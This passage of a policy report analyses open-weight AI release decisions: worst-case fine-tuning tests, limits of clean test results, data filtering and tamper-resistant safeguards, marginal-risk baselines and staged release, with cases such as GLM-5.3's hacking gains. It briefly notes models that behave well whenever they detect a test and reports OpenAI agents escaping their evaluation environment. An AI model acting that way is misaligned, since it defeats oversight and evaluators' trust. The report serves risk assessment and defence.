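The best published precedent would have been misleading. OpenAI had given gpt-oss extra training in hacking and gained almost nothing, but Z.ai worked on a much larger scale. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Z.ai trained the model in many simulated workspaces, more than its staff could build, and used AI agents to build the rest. Some workspaces rewarded the model for finding security flaws, as Z.ai intended, but its ability to exploit them grew faster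 than its designers had aimed for. On the model card, Z.ai admits that cyber ability developed "faster than we expected". Since the company that owned the data and ran the training was surprised, an outside tester in June had little chance of predicting the size of the jump.

A tester could still have learned something by training GLM-5.2 on security tasks for a few weeks and plotting its score against the amount of training. The plot would have shown whether the score was levelling off or still climbing. If it was climbing, the tester couldn't have known where it would stop, but would have had a reason not to treat the current score as the worst case. Z.ai also knew what it planned to do next, which no outsider did. A developer's plans for its next version are a good guide to what a well-funded group could make of the current one.

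Whether GLM-5.3 counts as part of GLM-5.2's worst case depends on the attacker the evaluator assumes. Tse and colleagues want developers to consider what a well-resourced group, meaning one comparable to the developer, could extract through fine-tuning, and GLM-5.3 counts by that standard. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a budget in the millions. Z.ai's model card doesn't give the cost of the extra training, so nobody outside the company can tell whether GLM-5.3 counts by OpenAI's standard.

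The stricter standard is very demanding, because a developer would have to hold back any base model that its own staff could make dangerous within a few months. Published weights would save money even for a group with those resources, because building the base model is a large part of the expense. A sensible middle course is to imagine a group that has plenty of money for later training but no base model of its own. OpenAI did something close to this.

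Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test again after any important change to a model's data, later training, tools or form of release. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 again, and it held the weights back for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. But this rule works only for the developer's own versions, because when a stranger trains GLM-5.2 in private, nobody else knows there is a new version to test.

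### What a clean result can prove

Even a fixed model can pass every test and still fail many times in use. Suppose testers put 3,000 dangerous requests to a model and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *f*)^*n*. With *f* at 0.1% and *n* at 3,000, that chance is about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 failures in 10 million uses.

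A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of tests.

| Tests with no failures | Failure rate could be as high as | Failures in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

Real tests are often much smaller. CAISI used 30 malicious requests to check whether models would refuse to help with hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, but even if it had refused all 30, its true failure rate could have been about 10%. The same reasoning applies to tests of ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in July 2026 the American and British government institutes found that Kimi K3 couldn't achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. If those were a random sample of similar flaws, the model might still succeed with 7% of them. The same calculation gives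 45% for gpt-oss, which failed on all five simulated networks. Four of the five were easy, though, so these failures are stronger evidence about harder networks than that figure suggests.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of the same 30 questions provide little more evidence than 30 tests. Attackers also look for requests that work, rather than choosing them at random, and try again when they fail. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds on average, someone who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

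More importantly, the limit applies only to the model that was tested. Fine-tuning produces a different model, and 3,000 refusals by the original are no evidence of how often the new one will refuse. Testing the released version more therefore can't replace a worst-case test.

More testing also doesn't solve the problem that models are getting better at recognising tests, since a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test will pass 30 million as easily as 3,000. Worst-case evaluation is less vulnerable to this, because training that rewards a model for doing the dangerous task well makes it harder for the model to hold back. The evaluator still can't be sure that the training has brought out all of the model's abilities.

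### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

If a developer can't measure exactly what others will make from its weights, it can try to limit what they could make, for example by filtering the training data.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. Their software searched each document for a list of suspicious terms. The strict version discarded every document with at least two of them, or 8.4% of the main training data. In a looser version, used for part of the data, a small language model checked the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. The looser filter took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The models trained on filtered data did as well as the ordinary one on unrelated subjects.

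The researchers then attacked the models by training them further on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this well, whereas earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning did not affect the filtered models, but it quickly undid the rival defence that the researchers had added to an ordinary model after training.

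This is the best result so far for any safeguard inside the weights, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. Lambert's estimate for running a large model implies a price of $4 an hour per chip, so the attack would cost roughly $140. OpenAI's imagined attacker could spend at least 7,000 times as much. Attacking a bigger model would cost more, but the experiment doesn't show how well filtering would withstand a determined, well-funded group.

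Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, as a search tool might. The filtered models did well with these passages. Adding a second defence, which scrambles a model's internal handling of dangerous subjects, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

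O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the passage with a search tool can also read it without a model's help. That is a fair point about a single fact, but it is less reassuring for a project that requires someone to understand and combine dozens of technical papers, which is where a novice would most want that help.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, using documents that another AI model had rewritten to contain errors. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well on multiple-choice tests.

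OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. Wallace and colleagues report that the company removed hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half, but gpt-oss was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. One likely explanation is that a model can still learn a lot from half of a large dataset. Wallace and colleagues suggest that if removing the data had so little effect, an attacker who trains the model on more biology may not gain much quickly either.

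Casper and colleagues compare a wider range of attempts and conclude that filtering can work when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. They also conclude that it does not build lasting safeguards for narrow scientific topics or against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. They leave open whether it can limit hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. GLM-5.2's dangerous ability grew out of its skill at programming, which was the main reason people wanted it, so filtering would have been an awkward remedy.

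*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) gives some evidence against the worry that bigger models might learn a forbidden subject from the scraps a filter misses. The experiments removed individual tokens, instead of whole documents, from the training data of models that differed a hundredfold in the computing power used to train them. Filtering became more effective as that power increased. In models with 1.8 billion weights, it made training about 7,000 times less efficient at teaching the unwanted subject. Even an inaccurate filter worked well if the researchers set it to remove more. But models of that size are tiny by current standards, and the 7,000 figure doesn't measure how much an attacker would have to spend to teach the subject afterwards.

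### Safeguards meant to survive further training

Many developers already have a trained model and don't want to start again with cleaner data. Tamper-resistant training changes an existing model's weights to try to make later harmful training fail or take much more effort. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reported the first method to withstand demanding attacks in its inventors' own tests. Other researchers soon found that the method could fail after small changes to the attack, even a different random starting point.

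*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that the whole field has this problem. It examined 15 recent defences and found that each assumed a limited attacker, for example one who trains only briefly or changes the weights only slightly. Real attackers don't have to keep to those limits. The developer must choose a defence before release, and the attacker can then examine the weights and decide how long to keep trying.

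Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defences on four open-weight models by continuing the same attack for longer. All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than the one they started from, though this counts any increase, however small. The average increase was 0.37 on a scale from zero to one. On one Llama model, in the harshest setting, the six defended versions finished almost exactly as harmful as a version with no defence. However, one defence kept one model's harmfulness low throughout, and in some runs the attack also damaged the model's general ability, a partial success for the defender. They conclude that these defences usually delay an attacker and that developers shouldn't yet treat them as durable.

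An exaggerated claim that a model's defences are durable can do harm if a developer relies on it when deciding to publish the model. *TamperBench* (2026) introduced the first standard test of such claims and compared 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, under nine kinds of tampering. A shared test makes it harder for inventors to choose an attack that suits their own defence, but it still covers only the attacks its designers thought to include.

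Some researchers get stronger protection by assuming more about the attacker. In *Gradient Immunity* (2026), the developer publishes most of the weights but protects a small part that matters for safety, for instance by encrypting it. The analysis excludes attackers who delete, replace or retrain the protected part, on the grounds that this costs much more than ordinary fine-tuning and that anyone who could afford it could train their own harmful model. That leaves out the attacker OpenAI worried about, who can pay for a lot of further training but can't build a comparable model. The defence may still be useful against people with small budgets.

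Most of these defences try to preserve refusals or keep knowledge hidden, so they don't address what happened between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) tries to address that problem by stopping a published model from learning one chosen ability from new data, while leaving it useful for everything else. For GLM-5.2, such a defence would have had to let people improve the model's programming without making it better at building attacks. Z.ai's own training shows how hard that would be, since the company set out to build a better programmer that could also find flaws, and got one that was much better at exploiting them.

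## Comparing a release with what is already available

Even if tests find that a model could help someone do harm, publishing its weights adds little danger if that person can already get the same help elsewhere. This added danger is called marginal risk, and by January 2025 experts broadly agreed that it was the right way to judge the risks of openness, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). They have agreed less about what to compare a release with.

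### The six steps

*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor et al., December 2023) called marginal risk the critical question and found little evidence about it. Two months later, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed a way to assess that risk by adapting threat modelling, in which security engineers work out who might attack a system, how, and what defences already exist. One harm the paper analysed was sexual images of real people, altered without their consent.

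1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and with what resources. Here it is mostly individuals, or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, who make images of public figures or people they know.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and by 2020 a Telegram bot using older AI methods had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
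3. List the existing defences. The software was already widespread, but social media platforms could remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinated takedowns between them.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk. People had fine-tuned them to make sexual images of particular individuals, and anyone could use the resulting models with much less skill than Photoshop requires. There were already real victims. The developer of a closed image model can block such requests.
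5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop them spreading. Platforms can still remove models tailored for this purpose and the images themselves, though some sharing happens in anonymous or encrypted channels.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already released.

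Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open-weight models added considerable risk here. They reached the opposite conclusion about searching for flaws in software, because attackers already had free programs for this and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open-weight models instead. They also assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools, and that more capable models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. After GLM-5.3's $1,000 attack on Firefox, anyone repeating the assessment would have to reconsider both the evidence and the assumptions. Published weights stay public even if the estimate of their marginal risk goes out of date, which can happen within months.

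Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. A study might show, for instance, that a language model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens without checking whether a web search gives the same information. Stanford HAI, the university institute that published the 2023 brief, called one MIT study a cautionary tale for leaving out such comparisons. A study without this comparison can't settle whether the danger is large or small.

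Kapoor and colleagues did not present the six steps as a complete guide to release decisions. The steps leave out the benefits of publishing, the downsides of not publishing, and harms nobody has thought of yet.

### Choosing a baseline

An evaluator compares a new model with a baseline, and changing the baseline can reverse the result. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks on Chrome from known flaws.

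| Baseline | Baseline's score | Kimi K3 compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| A novice with no AI | 0% (assumed) | 32 points higher |
| GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model | 24% | 8 points higher |
| Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model | 57% | 25 points lower |

Kimi K3 could therefore pass for a large new danger, a small step, or no advance at all.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from those that include the most dangerous models already available. It found that AI companies' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used. A baseline without modern AI is best for judging how much danger AI has added in total. To judge what its own release would change, a developer needs to compare the release with what attackers can already get.

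A closed model's full abilities are a poor guide to what attackers can get from it, because a criminal who pays for the model also gets its safeguards. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, switched off the safeguards around closed models when it measured their abilities. This is the right way to measure capability, but it makes closed models look like better substitutes for an open-weight model than they are. In Fasano and colleagues' tests, simple techniques never got past the safeguards on the protected Claude models. Safeguards on closed models can also fail, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, so the evaluator should measure how well they hold. The fairest comparison is between the open-weight model with its safeguards removed and what a determined attacker could get from the closed model with its safeguards on.

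Other open-weight models are closer substitutes, but two models with the same score aren't necessarily equally useful to an attacker. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list three conditions under which a second dangerous model would add no misuse risk. Attackers must know about the first model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths.

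Price can matter too. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. At advertised prices, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Success rates don't reflect that difference, which would matter a great deal to someone who wants to attack thousands of targets.

Companies have also used competitors' behaviour as a baseline. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little risk. OpenAI had a similar rule but promised to announce any such change and to remain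 more protective than the rival.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply such rules accurately, since companies struggle to measure their own models and know less about anyone else's. They also find the reasoning odd by the standards of other industries, and can't imagine a regulator letting an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have made him ill. Each mine could argue that he would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine, but some courts would hold all five liable.

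*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same objection using the example of a laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory's conduct doesn't become acceptable because another laboratory is just as careless. This is a good argument about responsibility, but it doesn't show that marginal risk is the wrong measure of what a release will change. A developer can use marginal risk to predict the consequences of a release without treating a rival's recklessness as an excuse for its own.

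### Three assessments from the summer of 2026

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab explained its decision to publish the Inkling models. Neither Inkling nor the smaller Inkling-Small was among the most capable models at the time, so the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed.

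The company tested the models in three ways. First, its staff checked what the models knew about weapons and hacking and whether they could use that knowledge. The staff also tried many other kinds of harmful requests, including ones in 17 languages that combined text, images and sound, as well as harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Second, four outside organisations had early access. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI tested general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users. Finally, the company fine-tuned the models to estimate how dangerous others could make them.

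Inkling scored about the same as other open-weight models in the internal tests, and the company concluded from all three kinds of evidence that publishing it was unlikely to add material risk. The company recognised that a model can add risk even if it doesn't outscore existing models, and considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

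The Inkling assessment was unusually thorough. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of its proposed criteria for testing them, and most met none. The weakness of the Inkling assessment is its baseline, which soon went out of date. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks after the company published its explanation, and released the weights later that month. By September, a model could have been more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at building attacks and still have matched "existing open-weight models".

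Government testers mostly compared new models with closed ones. CAISI combined results from many tests, adjusting for the difficulty of each task, and judged that GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The gap with closed models varied widely between tests. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on graduate-level science questions, against 93% for Mythos Preview, but 42% against 80% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language. Developers can't train on a private test, and many models now get close to full marks on the public ones, so the larger gap is probably a better guide to difficult work. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

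CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct. A comparison of science scores would miss this difference, because a closed model with the same knowledge may refuse to answer.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights. It describes a simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

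The two institutes put the comparison with American models first and concluded that Kimi K3 was significantly below the frontier. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and both averages and comparisons with the frontier make that result look less important than it is. All the earlier successes that the institutes report were by closed models, the best of which finished six or seven times out of ten. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker, so the result doesn't mean that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run company. Even so, if its true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of at least one success.

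### How far open-weight models trail

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag in hacking at four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a security expert, and ran each model ten times on The Last Ones.

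| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

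On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months before it, so its lag was longer than the headline range. The institute gives this test less weight than the short tasks because the test had only a few simulated networks. The institute also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

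UK AISI warned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump closed models made in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In August, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos on ExploitBench. This is only one test, and Z.ai did part of the measurement itself, but it suggests that the lag didn't grow much after the April jump. The lag may be longer in other fields. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year on prominent general tests, but nobody has published a comparable figure for dangerous biology.

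The institute sees the lag as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Publishing the weights of a frontier model would remove that time, while publishing a model that is six months behind and no better than existing open-weight models would remove very little of it.

### How small steps add up

Suppose each new open-weight model raises the risk of some harm by 10% compared with the last, and everyone agrees that 10% is acceptable. After six releases the risk is 1.1⁶ times what it was, an increase of 77%.

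| Release | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 10% | 61% |
| 6 | 10% | 77% |

Bengio and colleagues give the same warning in general terms, that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one even if each release looks acceptable. Critics call this the boiling frog problem. The ExploitBench scores follow this pattern, though a test score doesn't measure risk. The best open-weight score rose from 24% with GLM-5.2 in June to 32% with Kimi K3 in July, which looked like a modest step, and then to 54% with GLM-5.3 in August, more than double the June score.

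*marginal risk is bs* points out that a developer can pass any test of marginal risk, without slowing down, by releasing smaller improvements more often. The total risk also depends on the number of developers. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, the total rises by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year.

The 10% figure also doesn't show that each release adds more risk than the last. If the risk starts at 100, the first release adds 10 and the sixth adds 16. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

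Risk doesn't have to compound, because defences can improve between releases. In the example, total risk stays level if defenders cut it by about 9% after each release. Risk also doesn't compound when a model merely duplicates an existing one. European transport regulators have a rule, known by its French initials GAMAB, that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the best existing one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares marginal risk to this rule, but the rule is stricter than the way AI developers reason because it allows no increase in risk. A developer that tolerates a small increase with each release can pass the marginal risk test every time while the total climbs.

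One remedy is to compare every release with a fixed baseline. If developers had agreed at the start to allow a total increase of no more than 25%, they would have stopped at the third release in the table. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this reasoning to open weights and calls it bad policy to compare each open release only with the one before. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks developers to state which baseline they use and to prepare ways of reducing the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

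Using only a fixed baseline can also lead to bad decisions. By 2026 almost any useful model was well ahead of the technology of 2023, so a developer that compared new models only with that older technology might withhold one that added nothing to what criminals already had, losing the benefits of release without making anyone safer. It is sensible to use both a fixed baseline, to track the total change over time, and a current one, to judge the effect of the next release.

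Tse and colleagues recommend another remedy, cumulative review, in which developers periodically check whether the overall trend in abilities should change their threshold for release. This could have caught the two-month rise on ExploitBench, but only if the review covered more than one company, since Moonshot and Z.ai each contributed only part of it. A cap on how fast the total may rise, like the one Koh and Sanguanmoo propose for a single company, would also have to count all companies' releases together, because otherwise ten companies could each use the whole allowance.

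### When an existing model replaces the benefits too

Defenders of a release often argue that criminals already have something just as good. If so, honest users may have it too, and the release will do less good as well as less harm.

In the earlier two-period example, publishing at once was worth 8, and waiting to learn whether the model was dangerous was worth 9. Suppose an existing model already provides some of the benefit or causes some of the harm, so the release adds only the rest.

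| What the release still adds | Publish now | Wait and learn |
|---|---|---|
| All the benefit and all the harm | 8 | 9 |
| Half the benefit and half the harm | 4 | 4.5 |
| All the benefit and half the harm | 14 | 9 |
| Half the benefit and all the harm | −2 | 4.5 |

If the benefit and the harm shrink equally, waiting is still better, although less is at stake because both options are worth half as much. Publishing is better only when the harm shrinks more than the benefit. With these numbers, if the benefit falls by half, the harm has to fall by more than 54%. Testing also costs money. If waiting required tests that cost 0.7, it would still be better in the first row but not in the second, so a developer can reasonably do less testing when little is at stake.

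Compared with what is already available, a release's added harm is likely to shrink more than its added benefit when attackers can easily use the existing model but honest users can't. For example, a company may be unable to use a model whose licence forbids commercial work, but a fraudster will ignore the licence. A new model that is good at a neglected language can also bring a large benefit while adding little to what a hacker can do.

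A closed model usually has the opposite effect, because most ordinary users can get what they need from it while its safeguards block at least some criminals. Publishing an open-weight equivalent then adds only part of the benefit but most of the harm (last row of the table). The main users who would still benefit are hospitals that can't send out their records and researchers who need the weights. An equally capable closed model may therefore be a reason against publishing, even if a developer cites it as a reason to publish.

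Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their six steps leave out benefits. An evaluator could account for benefits by repeating the steps for honest users, asking who would benefit, what they use now, and how much better off the new model would make them. Few evaluators do this, perhaps because few people doubt that a new model will be useful.

### The first model past a threshold

Being unable to withdraw a model matters less when an equivalent one is already permanently public. Even if the developer could recall every copy of the new model, attackers would go on using the existing one. In the two-period example, the loss from being unable to withdraw the model is 5, but it falls to 0.5 if existing models already account for 90% of both the benefit and the harm.

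A release matters most when the model is the first to give people a dangerous ability. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* gave an extreme example in which each of several developers has an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, and the first to succeed has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. With one developer, the risk of disaster is 72%. A second adds about 14 percentage points, and a third about 3. The post's author conceded that the original argument was too simple. Each further release of weights likewise adds less risk when one model is enough for an attacker's purpose.

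An existing model counts as equal to a new release only if it is as useful to an attacker, including after further training. GLM-5.2 and another model might have had the same hacking score in June 2026, but only one of them might have been a good enough base for something like GLM-5.3. The existing model must also be easy to find. After Microsoft took down VibeVoice, determined users could still get copies, but casual users were deterred. An equally capable voice model on a popular official page would have brought those casual users back.

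Some developers also compare a release with models they expect others to publish soon. If an equal open-weight model will arrive in five months anyway, the release causes five months of extra harm rather than permanent harm. This reasoning is correct if the forecast is, but the forecast may be wrong. Even a few months can be valuable, as they were for the defenders with early access to Mythos. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also warns that companies may each behave recklessly because they expect the others to. If they do, each company's forecast helps make the others' forecasts come true.

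Tse and colleagues would decide how much scrutiny a model gets by comparing it with the best closed models. Models ahead of those would get the most intensive testing and outside audits, models level with them standard tests, and models well below them lighter checks. This is a practical way to spare small developers, but it can miss the first dangerous open-weight model. When the best closed models can already attack a company network, an open-weight model well behind them could still be the first that anyone can download and use to do the same. Kimi K3 was significantly below the frontier when it completed The Last Ones. Developers should therefore check whether any open-weight model can already do what theirs can, as well as how far theirs is behind the best closed model.

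## Opening access in stages

After testing a model and comparing it with what is already public, a developer may still not know whether publishing the weights is safe. It can then try a staged release, letting a few people use the model, watching what happens, and letting in more people if nothing goes wrong. The developer can close access again as long as the weights stay on its own machines. Staging therefore lets it learn from several reversible decisions before it makes the irreversible decision to publish.

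### The stages

| Stage | What the developer can learn | What it can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | What the model can do, and how it behaves in staff's daily work | Access, but not harm already done |
| Vetted testers | What specialists can get out of it | Access, by closing a few accounts |
| Monitored service | What the public does with it, including rare faults | Access, and the model's behaviour |
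| Hosted fine-tuning | What people train it to do, and whether its safeguards survive | The same, and it can delete the modified versions |
| Controlled download | How well it works on other people's machines | Very little, once a recipient leaks it |
| Public weights | Whatever outsiders choose to report | Almost nothing |

Even internal use carries some risk. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 was still being tested. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from the environment where the company was measuring their hacking ability.

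Vetted testers, such as security firms, can show what an expert could do with the model. Their behavior reveals little about how criminals would use it, because the developer chose them for their honesty. A monitored service is open to the public, including some criminals, and the developer can read the logs to see how people use the model.

Hosted fine-tuning is the closest thing to a trial run for publishing the weights. Customers send in training data, and the developer trains a modified version on its own machines and keeps the weights. The developer can see which changes people want and check whether harmless ones weaken the model's refusals. But someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid a service the developer can monitor, so this stage can't replace a worst-case evaluation.

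Letting approved recipients download the weights under a licence is, in practice, very close to publishing them, as Meta found when LLaMA leaked. Unless a developer trusts every recipient to guard the file, it needs nearly as much evidence for this stage as for full publication.

### GPT-2

OpenAI made staged release famous in 2019. On 14 February it announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages, but published only the smallest of four versions. It withheld the others because it feared malicious uses such as spam and fake news, though it let selected journalists try the full model through an interface. It published the larger versions over the next nine months.

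| Date in 2019 | Number of weights | Share of the full size |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

In its November announcement, *GPT-2: 1.5B Release*, OpenAI reported that researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of the model. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the half-size one 6.72, so publishing the full model seemed to add little. Other researchers had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought was too low to rely on detection alone. The company said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

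That last finding is weak evidence, because a spammer who runs GPT-2 on their own computer has no reason to tell OpenAI. Still, the feared surge in fake text didn't happen, and critics had doubted from the start that it would. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed research at Nvidia, said there was no evidence that GPT-2 could do what OpenAI feared, and called the company's approach the "opposite of open".

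Each of OpenAI's four steps put model weights online permanently. OpenAI released the smaller, weaker models first, hoping that any serious misuse would show up before the strongest was out. This approach works if danger grows steadily with size, but it would have given no warning about GLM-5.3, which is the same size as GLM-5.2 and far better at building attacks.

Irene Solaiman, who worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI and later moved to Hugging Face, generalised the idea in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). She described six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. She wanted to replace the choice between open and closed with a range of options, each balancing the risk of misuse against the risk of concentrating power. The levels describe well how much outsiders can do with a model, but for a developer worried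 about irreversibility, moving from an API to a download matters far more than any of the earlier steps.

### GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. According to Axios, the company said it needed time to test and strengthen its safety controls because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai would give the model first to a select group of launch partners, then widen the group "through a consistent and responsible process". Only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions, through a "trusted access" programme. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights before. Wagner had a tie to Z.ai, since Concordia AI had written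 its risk framework jointly with the company, but the delay was a real change in practice.

Z.ai has been more open about some participants than others. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names two universities, Tsinghua and Nankai, and several Chinese security companies, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, that had helped Z.ai test the model. These testers, who may or may not be the launch partners, together found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS.

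The delay covered only the full model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which appeared while the full model's weights were still due, reports that Z.ai had already published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence. Anthropic later tested Flash too, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the model turned a known flaw in Chrome into a working attack after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention. At Z.ai's prices, the run would have cost $20.40. A developer that stages a model's release for safety reasons has to stage the release of its smaller versions as well, or at least test them to the same standard first.

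Z.ai published the full model's weights at the end of the two weeks. On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the best American models. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, which tests building attacks on Chrome, while the best American model scored 100%. On ExploitGym, a broader test of the same skill, the scores were 9.4% and 44.4%.

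Anthropic's assessment followed on 29 September and made the gap look much smaller. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On a set of 100 tasks using other open-source software, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 never succeeded. One of Anthropic's researchers also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, spending less than an hour of their own time on it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read a visitor's files.

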